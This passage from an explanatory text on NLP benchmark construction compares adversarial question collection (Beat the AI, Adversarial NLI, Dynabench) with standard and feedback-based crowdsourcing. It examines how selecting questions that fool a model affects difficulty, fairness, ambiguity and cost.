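For each adversary, Kaushik and colleagues built three sets of questions about the same passages. The fooled set contains questions the adversary got wrong. The mixed set is a random sample of all the questions that workers wrote to fool the adversary, whether or not they succeeded. The standard set comes from workers who wrote questions without a model.

Suppose a worker trying to fool BERT writes five questions about the Orrin ferry, and two of them fool it. Only those two can enter the fooled set, but any of the five can enter the mixed set. The standard set's questions about the ferry come from someone who never interacted with BERT.

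The workers who wrote the mixed set were trying to fool BERT and those who wrote the standard set weren't, but neither set was filtered by whether BERT failed. A difference between these sets should therefore show the effect of trying to fool BERT. The fooled and mixed sets come from the same workers, with the same instructions and bonus, so a difference between them shows the effect of keeping only the questions that fooled BERT.

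To measure difficulty, the researchers tested models that had learned only from the original training data, which consisted of questions people had typed into Google. These models had seen none of the new questions. Their F1 scores on the three sets built around BERT were:

| Set | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled: only the questions that BERT got wrong | 17.1 | 16.7 |
| Mixed: a random draw from all attempts to fool BERT | 45.2 | 44.5 |
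| Standard: no model present | 49.1 | 50.1 |

BERT scored 3.9 points lower on the mixed set than on the standard set, and 28.1 points lower on the fooled set than on the mixed set. For RoBERTa, the differences were 5.6 and 27.8 points. The attempt to fool the model accounts for about an eighth of the total drop for BERT and a sixth for RoBERTa, and selection accounts for the rest.

BERT's score on the fooled set is low partly because a question could enter that set only if BERT's answer had an F1 below 0.4. RoBERTa's score is more informative, because RoBERTa was not used to select the questions but did just as badly on them. The questions were therefore not hard only because of weaknesses specific to BERT. However, the two models may share weaknesses, since they have similar designs and were trained on the same questions. Faulty questions would also lower both scores.

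### Why the effect of trying may be even smaller

A passage entered the three sets only if at least one question about it had fooled the adversary. This makes the mixed set look harder than the standard set even if the instruction has no effect.

To see why, suppose that every question has a 20% chance of fooling BERT, regardless of who wrote it, and that one worker in each group writes five questions about each passage. The worker trying to fool BERT succeeds at least once on 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, of the passages. If the researchers keep only those passages, 0.20/0.67, or about 30%, of that group's remaining questions fool BERT. Only 20% of the standard questions about the same passages would fool it, because those questions played no part in choosing the passages.

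This could produce the whole difference in BERT's scores. If questions that fool BERT have an average F1 of 17.1 and all others 57.1, the mixed set would average 45.2 and the standard set 49.1, which are the scores BERT got. The same calculation for RoBERTa gives 48.4 on the standard set, 1.7 points below its actual score.

The 20% figure is invented, and the calculation assumes that all passages are equally hard. If some passages are hard no matter who writes the questions, choosing them lowers the scores on both sets and creates a smaller difference between them. So the calculation suggests that 4 to 6 points is an overestimate, but it doesn't prove that trying to fool the system had no effect.

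The mixed set also doesn't show what failed attempts are like, because it includes successful ones. Removing the successful attempts would have made the comparison with the standard set unfair, since that set contains questions that would have fooled BERT if it had been there. But including them means that the 28-point difference between the mixed and fooled sets understates how much harder the successful attempts were than the failed ones. If 30% of the mixed set were successful attempts, for instance, the failed ones would average about 57, 40 points above the fooled set.

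Finally, workers with an adversary got the instruction to fool it, the bonus and the live answers together. The study had no group that tried to fool an imaginary robot, and none that earned a bonus without seeing the model's answers, so it can't show how much of the small effect came from the instruction's wording alone, which is all the workers of 2015 had.

### A trial in which almost every attempt failed

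In the randomized trial in *Models in the Loop*, Bartolo and colleagues avoided the passage-selection problem by comparing the groups' questions without first choosing passages on which someone had fooled the model. Trying to fool the model roughly tripled the validated fooling rate, but only from about 13 to 37 successes in a set of 2,000 questions.

This adversary was much harder to fool than the BERT model in the earlier study. Its training data included SQuAD, AdversarialQA, and automatically generated questions meant to make it more robust. A dataset builder who kept only the questions that fooled it would have a set it couldn't answer, even though it answered nearly all of the workers' questions correctly.

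Workers who tried to fool the model still saved time, spending 81 minutes writing for each question that fooled it, compared with 3.2 hours under standard collection. A benchmark builder who wants only questions that a strong model gets wrong can therefore get them faster by asking workers to fool the model than by filtering ordinary questions. But the instruction changed the average question much less than the final dataset would suggest.

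### Selection without a game

Selecting questions after they are written can make a benchmark harder. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) started with 2,665 questions about Taiwan and removed the 969 that all seven models on a panel answered correctly. Qwen3.8-27B, which was not on the panel, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the remaining 1,696 questions.

These figures imply that the outside model answered about 95% of the removed questions correctly. The removed questions were mostly easy for models in general, so removing them made the benchmark harder for the outside model too. This fits RoBERTa's low score on the questions that had fooled BERT. However, OpenTWBench used a much milder filter. It kept a question if even one of seven models got it wrong, whereas BERT had got every question in the fooled set wrong.

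Part of the difficulty depends on which models make the selection. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examines panels of models whose failures decide which programming tasks stay in a benchmark. Models on the panel lose points compared with models outside it, because the tasks they solved are more likely to be removed. On panels of eight, this penalty was 4.05 points when the researchers scored the same answers that had decided the selection, and 1.24 points when they scored the models' answers to another version of the tasks. Most of the penalty therefore came from the particular answers used for the selection, but some remained when the models tried again.

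Selection also changes what a low score means. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) built a grammar benchmark in 30 languages by having professional linguists write sentences, check one another's work and select the hardest. Models had to judge whether each sentence was grammatical. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best of more than 50 models scored 0.36, and most were near chance. Because the sentences were selected to be difficult for current models, these scores don't measure the share of ordinary grammatical errors that a model would miss.

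### What workers asked when they could see the answers

Although the attempt had only a small effect on difficulty, it changed what workers asked about. Kaushik and colleagues counted the first words of the questions in equally large parts of the three BERT sets:

| First word | Fooled | Mixed | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 587 | 492 | 416 |
| Who | 159 | 182 | 220 |
| When | 50 | 103 | 148 |

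Questions beginning with "when" usually ask for a date, and those beginning with "who" for a person or organisation. BERT seems to have been good at both. Workers who saw it answer them correctly had a reason to ask something else, and the "when" questions they did write were less likely to fool it.

The mixed set contains only 103 "when" questions, which suggests that workers changed what they asked. If they had asked the same questions as the standard group, and the mixed set contained more wins only because of how the researchers chose the passages, the earlier calculation would predict about 136.

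Workers also wrote more questions that required numerical reasoning. In samples of 100 questions, 18 in the mixed set and 11 in the fooled set required it, compared with 7 in the standard set. The samples are small, so the difference between 18 and 11 may be due to chance. Workers in *Beat the AI* had asked for numbers less often, but this is consistent with the increase in numerical reasoning, because a model can easily copy a year from a passage and still be unable to work out how many years passed between two events.

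One would expect live feedback to produce these shifts. The workers of 2015 had to guess what a robot would find hard, whereas workers facing BERT could learn within a few questions that it was good at dates. But the bonus gave them a reason to use that information, so the study can't show whether feedback alone would have had the same effect.

Although the researchers had told them not to, some workers exploited a weakness in the model by asking about the structure of the passage instead of its content. For the Orrin passage, such a question might be "What is the last word of the second sentence?" A language model trained on people's Google searches probably had no questions like this in its training data.

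Anyone checking the question would agree that the answer is "café", so the question would pass an answerability check. It would probably also fool the model, and it would widen the human-model gap. But it tests whether a system can count sentences rather than understand what happened to the ferry. Keeping it out of a reading test would require a rule about what questions may cover and someone to enforce that rule.

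### A skewed sample

Kaushik and colleagues also trained models on the new questions, and the results are further evidence that the adversarial questions are unusual. Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial datasets than models trained on standard questions, but worse on a varied collection of datasets from other sources.

One possible reason, based on the counts, is that a model trained on the fooled set gets about a third as much practice with "when" questions as one trained on the standard set. Similarly, in a benchmark made of questions that fooled BERT, dates count for about a third as much in the final score as they would in a standard benchmark. Giving dates less weight would be reasonable if the builder had decided that they matter less, but here it happened because one model was already good at them.

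The trial in *Models in the Loop* had a different result. Bartolo and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 questions from each group and tested it on a collection of other reading datasets. The model scored 58.8 after training on questions from workers who had tried to fool the adversary, and 52.0 after training on standard questions. Fewer than 2% of the adversarial questions had fooled the adversary, so the attempts must have been useful for some reason other than fooling it.

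Results from the workers who had no adversary but got difficult suggestions from an assistant support the same conclusion. Their questions fooled the adversary more than twice as often as questions from workers who were trying to fool it, yet a model trained on the assisted workers' questions scored only 54.3 on the other datasets.

The two studies differ in several ways that might explain the conflict. Bartolo and colleagues used a stronger adversary and much smaller training sets, and they note that adversarial questions are especially helpful when there are few examples. They suggest this is because adversarial questions are more diverse.

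### Twenty rounds instead of one

Wallace and colleagues suspected that a single round of collection was too short to show the benefits of adversarial questions. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, they ran 20 rounds on ten paragraphs. Workers read a paragraph and wrote some statements that were definitely true given the paragraph and some that were not. One group wrote without a model, one tried to fool a model that stayed the same, and one tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 statements.

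The groups worked at the same times of day, and nobody could belong to more than one. The researchers kept statements whether or not they had fooled the model, as long as other workers agreed on the label. Differences between the groups therefore reflect the attempt and the label check, without the much stronger effect of keeping only wins:

| | No model | Fixed model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
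| Share that passed the label check | 69.9% | 64.6% | 62.8% |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Label guessed correctly from the statement alone | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |

Workers who were trying to fool a model wrote longer and more complex statements, and more of these failed the check. A statement passed if all three people who labelled it agreed, or if four out of five did after the first three disagreed. Trying to fool the model lowered agreement by 5 to 7 percentage points. The statements that failed may have been faulty or too hard for some readers.

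The last row measures annotation artifacts, which are clues to the label in a statement's wording. All three groups left some, but the two that faced a model left fewer. Part of this improvement comes from a more even balance of labels. Always guessing the more common label would be right about 58.5% of the time for the group without a model and 54.6% for the group with the retrained one. The gap between these two groups shrinks from nearly 6 points to about 2 when measured against these rates.

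Workers fooled the fixed model about equally often throughout, whereas the retrained model became harder to fool. The statements workers wrote against the retrained model also became more complex from round to round, while the other groups' statements stayed much the same. When a model's weaknesses don't change, workers can keep using the tricks that work, but retraining stops some of those tricks from working.

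For an independent test, the researchers and five invited experts wrote 1,000 new statements about the same paragraphs without using a model. They removed 21 on which too few crowdworkers chose the right label. Models trained on standard statements did best on this test for the first four rounds. After 20 rounds, the model trained on statements written against the retrained adversary did best, making 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as a standard one.

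This answers part of the objection that adversarial questions are a skewed sample. Over many rounds, workers who had to keep looking for new weaknesses covered enough of what could be asked about the ten paragraphs that their examples also helped with statements not written to fool a model. The benefit did not extend to two outside datasets, where the models from all three groups did about as well as one another and as the model they had started from.

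## Whose difficulty is it? Adversarial NLI and the tests of fairness and ambiguity

Wallace and colleagues had workers write statements over 20 rounds for a task called natural language inference (NLI). A system reads a passage (the context) and a statement about it (the hypothesis). In the usual version, it must decide whether the passage makes the statement definitely correct (entailment), definitely incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). For the invented Orrin passage, "Elin's sister bought the boat" is an entailment, "The boat carried no passengers after 1962" is a contradiction, and "Mara painted the café blue" is neutral.

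By 2019, the best models scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two large standard NLI datasets. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) set out to build a harder dataset that would last longer as a benchmark.

### Three rounds against stronger models

Mechanical Turk workers received a passage and a target label. They had to write a statement for which that label was correct but which the adversary model would label differently. After each attempt, they saw the probability the model assigned to each of the three labels. They stopped when they had fooled the model or used up their attempts (5 in the first round, 10 in each later round).

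Workers who fooled the model also wrote down why they thought it had made the mistake. One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd "believed they knew the name of the goose". The passage entails this, but the model labeled it neutral. The worker suspected that the word "believe" had made the statement look uncertain.

Two other people then labelled the example, and a third broke ties. The example counted as a validated success and earned the writer a bonus only if two of them agreed with the writer. The test sets contain only validated successes, with equal numbers of each label. Because the form prescribed the label, workers couldn't fill the dataset with whichever label the model handled worst.

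| Round | Adversary | Claimed fooling rate | Validated fooling rate | Average attempts per passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.68% | 18.33% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa, also trained on round 1 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa, also trained on rounds 1 and 2 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 6.4 |

In the second and third rounds, the team trained several copies of the model from different random starting points and picked one at random for each turn, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy. The third round used passages from news, fiction, transcripts and how-to guides as well as Wikipedia. Its validated rate on the Wikipedia passages alone was 6.92%.

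Validators confirmed about 62% of the claimed successes in the first round, but only about half in the other two. For AdVQA, a visual dataset from 2021, validators confirmed 86%.

### What the workers exploited

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020), in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset*, examined what a reader has to do to reach the right label. A linguist spent several hundred hours tagging all 3,200 examples in the development sets. Like the test sets, these contain only examples that fooled the model and passed validation. Numbers, such as dates and ages, were essential to 40.8% of the examples in round 1, 38.5% in round 2 and 20.3% in round 3.

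Workers seem to have adapted to the model they were trying to fool. Once a model has learned from one round's examples involving numbers, workers should fool it less often with numbers in the next. Williams and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but note that the passages also changed.

Their own figures suggest that the large drop in round 3 was due to the passages. Numbers were essential to 39.7% of all the Wikipedia examples. Rounds 1 and 2 contributed 1,000 of these each and round 3 only 200, so the share among round 3's Wikipedia examples must have been about 40%. In fiction, it was 3.5%. Workers facing the strongest model therefore relied on numbers about as often as before when the passage was full of them.

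Comparing the first two rounds, which both used Wikipedia, gives better evidence of adaptation. The share of examples that depended on things like negation, comparison, or cause and effect rose from 31.4% in the first round to 41.2% in the second.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

The models all scored below the 33% expected from random guessing on the rounds written to fool them. BERT scored 0% on round 1, because the test set contains only its mistakes. The RoBERTa models scored 19.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3, although they scored above 90% on SNLI and MultiNLI.

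Bowman and Dahl object that a test built to defeat current models guarantees low scores while hiding the abilities it should measure. Any model that makes mistakes would fail a test made entirely of questions it gets wrong. So low scores aren't enough to show that a test is good, nor are they necessary for a good test. Bowman and Dahl propose four other criteria for judging one.

First, a benchmark should be valid, meaning that a clearly higher score is strong evidence of greater ability at the task. It has to cover the whole range of language and skills that the task requires, and a set of questions that one model, the adversary, got wrong may not do so. A model can also outscore others on such a set just by making different mistakes from the adversary, and a developer could arrange this deliberately by not training on the text the adversary learned from.

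The second criterion is a reliable answer key. When people legitimately disagree about an answer, benchmark builders can discard the example or ask models to predict how people's answers divide. Bowman and Dahl cite a finding that 20% of the examples across several NLI datasets are significantly ambiguous.

Third, a benchmark needs enough statistical power to detect the differences that matter. A few thousand examples can usually distinguish a model that scores 80% from one that scores 81%. Distinguishing 98% from 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. This is an argument for hard questions, because a benchmark on which models score around 80% can be far smaller. But the 1,000 to 1,200 examples in each Adversarial NLI test set are too few to detect even a one-point difference reliably.

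The last criterion is that a benchmark should favour models without harmful social biases. Making the main questions harder doesn't help with this, and Bowman and Dahl recommend separate tests for such biases.

### The defence of a moving benchmark

Bowman and Dahl's main example of the adversarial approach was Dynabench, a website Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020 where people try to fool current models. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues describe its first four tasks, which include further rounds of Adversarial NLI and *Beat the AI*. They also answer common objections.

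They concede that unnatural questions are "a real risk", and recommend combining adversarial questions with ordinary ones so that a benchmark covers both average and worst cases. They concentrate on the worst case because a system may interact with people in critical settings, where its failures matter most.

They propose using several different kinds of model as adversaries so that a dataset doesn't depend too heavily on one model. The fourth NLI round uses two. On how to account for models that don't exist yet, they write, "Obviously, we can't". They assume that a varied group of good models is a reasonable substitute for future ones, but say they have no guarantee of this.

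Models might also forget old skills while workers concentrate on the latest weakness, so Kiela and colleagues would test models on every round and on good fixed benchmarks, perhaps giving recent rounds more weight. This would restore some of the coverage that Bowman and Dahl want, because a skill missing from one round may appear in another round or benchmark.

A changing benchmark also makes it hard to compare a new model with an old one. Kiela and colleagues point out that researchers in machine translation already accept new test sets every year. *Dynaboard* (Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) addresses the problem by having developers submit the model itself instead of its scores, so the platform can run old models on new questions.

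The remaining objection is cost. An Adversarial NLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MultiNLI. Kiela and colleagues hope that adversarial benchmarks will last long enough to justify the extra cost.

Later research hasn't settled whether they do. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, meaning that the scores no longer reliably separated the best models. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, while keeping the test questions secret made little difference. None of the study's six hypotheses concerned adversarial collection.

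### Scoring a model by how easily people fool it

The rate at which people fool a model can also serve as its score. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that how easily people fool a model measures its quality better than a fixed benchmark does. Because people write new questions for each model, no model is scored on questions collected because they fooled a different one.

Bowman and Dahl accept a version of the idea. They suggest using an ordinary benchmark for routine evaluation and holding occasional competitions to compare how hard it is to write valid questions that fool each of several systems. So the two sides disagree mainly about whether to keep the questions that fool one system as a test for other systems.

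A fair competition would have to hold the writers, passages, pay and rules constant. In Adversarial NLI, pay rose as the rounds got harder, and the limit on attempts doubled after the first round. A higher limit can lower the fooling rate by itself, because workers make more attempts on the passages where they are least likely to succeed. The better model may therefore not explain all of the drop in the fooling rate from 18.33% to 8.07%.

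The validated rate also depends on how it is counted. Kiela and colleagues report 33.24% for the four NLI rounds, while Nie and colleagues report 9.52% for the first three. The fourth round had added only about 1,000 examples to more than 169,000, so the two teams must have counted differently.

### How the choice of adversary can reverse a ranking

Suppose that two models answer the same 1,000 questions. Model A gets 900 right and model B gets 850. Both are right on 800 questions and both are wrong on 50. A builder who keeps only one model's failures gets one of these two tests (the numbers are invented):

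| Test | Questions | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 1,000 | 90% | 85% |
| Only those that A got wrong | 100 | 0% | 50% |
| Only those that B got wrong | 150 | 67% | 0% |

Model A is better than model B on the full set, but scores 50 points lower on the test made from the questions A got wrong. Retraining A would probably raise its score above zero, as it did for the model that AdVQA's questions were written to fool, but A could still score lower than B.

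The results of Nie and colleagues contain a real reversal. Both models below had learned from SNLI, MultiNLI and round 1, and RoBERTa had also learned from one other dataset:

| Test | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 86.3% | 90.9% |
| Round 1, written against BERT | 44.2% | 68.7% |
| Round 2, written against RoBERTa | 32.6% | 19.3% |

BERT's lead on round 2 is little evidence of its ability, because its score of 32.6% is about what random guessing would achieve. It leads only because RoBERTa scores below chance. Workers had selected examples that RoBERTa labeled incorrectly, and the copies of RoBERTa evidently made many of the same errors.

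More training reduced the disadvantage but didn't remove it. After training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on round 3 and another model, XLNet, scored 48.3%. RoBERTa was still ahead of XLNet on MultiNLI and on round 1.

### Eighteen adversaries

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests how general this problem is by using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary. Paying people to write questions against all 18 would have been expensive, so the researchers applied adversarial filtering to four existing datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI.

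Their filter, AFLite, uses the adversary's numerical summaries of the examples. It trains 64 simple classifiers on random parts of the training data, and each predicts the labels of the test examples from their summaries. The filter removes every test example that at least 75% of the classifiers get right. It then repeats the process with the remaining examples until few easy training examples are left to remove.

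Filtering with stronger adversaries generally made the tests harder for all but a few of the weakest models. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%.

Phang and colleagues then ranked the 18 models before and after filtering. A model usually fell several places on the test it had helped to filter, and it never rose. The few that didn't fall were among the weakest and had little or no room to drop. The version of the model used for filtering was trained separately from the version that took the test, so the handicap came from the underlying model and not from one set of answers.

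The rankings of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. This may mean that filtered tests are unreliable for comparing models, but Phang and colleagues also give a less worrying explanation. On the hardest versions of MultiNLI, all the models scored between about 35% and 45%, not far above chance, so a few lucky answers could move a model several places.

Either way, the test has become much less useful for ranking models. Akhtar and colleagues use the term "stagnation" for cases where the top models are indistinguishable but still below a benchmark's ceiling. Better models may later make such a benchmark useful again, but until then it separates the leading models no better than a benchmark that is too easy.

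Phang and colleagues also tested their models on questions that people had written to fool a live model. On rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI, most models performed at chance, and only the largest ones did better. RoBERTa, the adversary for both rounds, scored clearly below chance. Results on the questions from *Beat the AI* were broadly similar, with lower scores for all models and signs of a further drop for the adversary. Only two of the 18 models had been adversaries in these datasets, so they draw no firm conclusion about collecting questions this way. They advise against using the adversary's own score to measure how hard a dataset is.

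### Filtering keeps the contested examples

Five people had labelled each SNLI and MultiNLI example that Phang and colleagues filtered, and at least three had agreed on the official label. The researchers could therefore check how much people had agreed on the examples that survived:

| Adversary used as the filter | Agreement on MultiNLI | Agreement on SNLI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 88.1% |
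| BERT-Base | 81.3% | 79.2% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4% | 75.0% |
| Largest DeBERTa v3 | 73.2% | 73.2% |

On the full sets, an average of about 4.4 of the five people agreed, and after the strongest filter about 3.7 did. The examples that AFLite removed in its first pass had about 90% agreement, whichever model was the adversary.

Using a stronger model thus leaves a test on which people disagree more. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the surviving examples are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. (Faulty answer keys are also a problem in the expert exams of 2025 and 2026.) If the examples are ambiguous, scoring answers as simply right or wrong works poorly. The researchers suggest collecting more labels for such examples and asking models to predict how people's answers divide.

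To reduce dependence on one model, Kiela and colleagues propose using several adversaries at once. This might make the rankings fairer, but according to Phang and colleagues it wouldn't solve annotator disagreement, because every adversary they used led to a higher share of contested examples.

### Why looking for disagreement finds ambiguity

AFLite has no validators, whereas in Adversarial NLI, people checked every example claimed to have fooled the model. Li and Michael (2022) argue in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data* that searching for disagreement with a model favours arguable examples, but that keeping only examples on which people agree may remove too many arguable ones.

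Suppose half of people would label an example entailment and half would label it neutral. The model must output one label, so a worker can defend the other and claim to have fooled the model, even though it may have made no error.

To put this in symbols, let p(y|x) be the share of people who give label y to example x, and q(y|x) the probability that the model assigns to that label. The usual measure of the model's error, its loss, is

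L(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x),

where the sum runs over the three labels. If the model matches people exactly, q equals p, and the loss becomes

H(x) = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x).

This is the entropy of people's answers. It is zero when everyone agrees and highest when people divide evenly among the labels. A search for examples with a high loss would therefore lead to the most contested ones even if the model were perfect. To avoid this, Li and Michael subtract the entropy:

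L(x) − H(x) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x)/q(y|x)].

The result, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from people's answers. Three invented examples show the difference. Each involves only two labels, and the logarithms are natural:

| People's answers | Model's probabilities | Loss | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
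| 100% / 0% | 60% / 40% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 50% / 50% | 99% / 1% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.6 |

The first example has a higher loss than the second, although the model has nothing to learn from the first. People disagree about the third example, but the model is almost certain of its answer. That certainty is a serious error, and a good dataset would include the example.

Human validation is a rough substitute for subtracting the entropy. Under the rule in Adversarial NLI, an example that splits people evenly passes half the time, while one on which 90% of people agree with the writer passes about 97% of the time. The check removes some useless examples like the first, but is just as likely to remove ones like the third, because it reflects disagreement among people and not the model's confidence.

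The validation figures can't show which effect is stronger. About half of the claimed successes in rounds 2 and 3 passed validation. This would happen if every claim were evenly contested, but also if half were plain mistakes and the rest were clear successes.

### Testing for a blind spot

Li and Michael looked for the answer in the behaviour of trained models. If a dataset contains too few contested examples, a model that learns only from it may never learn to be unsure. They trained versions of RoBERTa on three collections:

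- ordinary examples only, from SNLI and MultiNLI (about 943,000);
- adversarial examples only, from Adversarial NLI (about 163,000);
- all of these together.

The test data came from ChaosNLI, in which 100 people labelled each example. Li and Michael used 1,514 of its examples from SNLI and 1,599 from MultiNLI. With so many labels per example, they could compare the probability a model gave each label with the share of people who chose it.

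The three models were about equally accurate on both clear and contested examples, but the model trained only on adversarial examples was far more confident. It gave nearly all the probability to one label much more often than the others did, and its confidence fell less as people disagreed more. Its KL divergence from people's answers was also much higher, especially on contested examples. When it gave a label more than 80% probability on an SNLI example, its confidence was less justified than that of the other models. The same comparison on MultiNLI was borderline.

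Adding the ordinary examples removed the problem. The model trained on everything behaved much like the one trained on ordinary examples alone.

These results fit the idea that Adversarial NLI contains too few contested examples, but Li and Michael offer other explanations. The test examples came from SNLI and MultiNLI, so they were unfamiliar material only for the adversarial model. Li and Michael would have expected unfamiliarity to lower its accuracy too, but its accuracy did not fall. Ordinary examples also outnumbered adversarial ones by almost six to one in the combined collection, so it is unclear how few ordinary examples would have been enough.

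If the shortage is real, validation may not be its main cause. Most of the training examples in Adversarial NLI are failed attempts to fool the model, which the model labelled as the writer intended. Nobody else checked them, so validators couldn't have removed contested examples from that part of the data. Workers may have written clearer examples from the start, a possibility Li and Michael also raise. A worker who wants the bonus has reason to look for an unmistakable error.

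Li and Michael cite an estimate that about 5% of the examples in Adversarial NLI have several defensible labels. The estimate comes from the published version of the tagging study, in which Williams and colleagues put ambiguous examples and wrong labels at roughly 3% to 5%. In one ambiguous example, the passage describes *Henry V* as a 2012 television film, and the statement is that *Henry V* "is 7 years old this year". The correct label could be contradiction or neutral, depending on when someone reads it.

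The 5% estimate is well below the 20% that Bowman and Dahl cite for several other NLI datasets, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 5% is one linguist's judgment of examples that had already passed validation, and a hundred ordinary readers might disagree about many that the linguist found clear. Li and Michael suggest studying the unfiltered data, which would show how many contested examples the workers wrote before validators discarded any.

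## Giving writers criteria, training and feedback instead

To keep one model's mistakes from shaping a benchmark, its builders can teach writers what makes a question hard instead of asking them to fool a model. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial on Mechanical Turk (*What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, 2021).

All four groups in the trial read passages of American English, such as phone calls, letters, magazine articles and fiction. They wrote two questions about each, with four answer options per question. All the groups had the same written criteria, with examples of good and bad questions. The passage had to answer the question, only one option could be right, the options should share few words with the passage, and the wrong options should tempt a careless reader.

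The baseline group got nothing else. The justification group also had to explain in one to three sentences how a reader would find the answer and what made the question challenging. The other two groups went through a tutorial and three practice rounds. In the tutorial, they compared pairs of questions and chose the one that was less ambiguous, harder or more creative, or that had better wrong options. After each practice round, they received feedback based on a rubric:

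| What the grader judged | Possible grades |
|---|---|
| Does the question have one clear answer? | Yes, no, or yes but the writer marked the wrong option |
| How closely must someone read the passage? | Five levels, from not at all to more than once |
| How creative is the question? | Four levels |
| Are the wrong options tempting? | Yes or no |

In the expert group, three researchers graded the questions. In the crowd group, researchers graded the first round, then promoted the best fifth of the workers to grade the other two rounds. Each worker learned how their scores compared with the average, which of their questions were ambiguous, and which were their best and worst.

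The grades also determined who could continue. The top 60% passed the tutorial and the top 80% passed each practice round. Of the 150 workers who finished the tutorial, 20% qualified for the final round, which produced the questions for the dataset.

### What expert feedback added

Ten people answered each of about 500 questions from every group. Nangia and colleagues based their main comparison on the questions where all ten agreed, since these are the least likely to be ambiguous. They tested RoBERTa and UnifiedQA, a model trained on 15 question-answering datasets:

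| Group | Human accuracy | RoBERTa's accuracy | Gap for RoBERTa | Gap for UnifiedQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.1% | 92.1% | 7.0 | 2.9 |
| Justification | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Crowd feedback | 98.6% | 88.9% | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Expert feedback | 99.3% | 85.4% | 13.9 | 6.7 |

Training with expert feedback doubled the human-model gap for RoBERTa and more than doubled it for UnifiedQA. The numbers of questions are small, however, and UnifiedQA's 6.7-point gap amounts to about 18 of the 271 questions on which everyone agreed.

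The result also depends on leaving out the questions people disagreed about, which made up 29% of the baseline sample and 42% of the expert sample. On the full samples, people scored 95.9% on the baseline questions and 92.8% on those from the expert group. RoBERTa's gap with people still grew, from 8.7 to 12.2 points, but UnifiedQA's barely changed, from 3.3 to 3.0, because expert feedback had made the questions about as much harder for people as for UnifiedQA.

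Asking for justifications did not help. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and nearly all of those were trivial, such as a remark that the question needs "good and deep knowledge". Pradhan and colleagues mention an earlier image-labelling experiment in which asking for justifications alone also did not make workers more accurate.

Feedback from other workers was less useful than feedback from experts, probably because it was less consistent. Agreement was 0.65 among the experts' grades and 0.33 among the workers', on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The difficulty of the crowd group's questions increased most after the first practice round, the only one that experts had graded.

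### Reading the criteria and learning them

The baseline workers seem to have followed the criteria only loosely. They were supposed to limit the words their options shared with the passage, but many of their options were one or two words copied from it. Their options averaged 3.7 words, compared with 9.1 in the expert group. Even without seeing the question, a version of RoBERTa trained for this test picked the right option for 69.9% of the baseline questions, compared with 52.0% of the expert group's. (Random guessing would score 25%.)

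All four groups had the criteria, so the trial can't show whether stating them helps. Workers who only read the criteria wrote much easier questions than workers who also practised using them and had experts grade the results.

But the trial doesn't separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. The expert group's final writers were those who had done best in the tutorial and practice rounds, while the baseline writers weren't selected this way. Some of the difference between the groups may come from dropping weaker writers. If selection accounts for most of the difference, a single entrance test would be cheaper than three rounds of feedback.

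Each question cost $1.75 in the baseline group, $2.00 with justifications and $3.76 with expert feedback, or $4.23 counting the experts' time. Crowd feedback cost the most, at $5.00, because it also required paying the workers who graded.

Most of the extra cost is for training, though. Each worker who qualified for the final round had earned about $120 for six or seven hours of training, and experts spent about half an hour per worker grading each round. After training, each question cost $1.75, the same as in the baseline group. Training and grading cost about $3,900 for the expert group's 1,580 questions. If the same writers had produced 10,000 questions, training and grading would have added only about 39 cents to the cost of each.

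### Changing the criteria every week

Another trial gives better evidence about the criteria themselves, because it did not drop workers for writing easy examples. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (NLU is natural language understanding), Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021) divided 121 workers into three groups of similar ability and collected examples in five week-long rounds. The task was natural language inference, as in Adversarial NLI.

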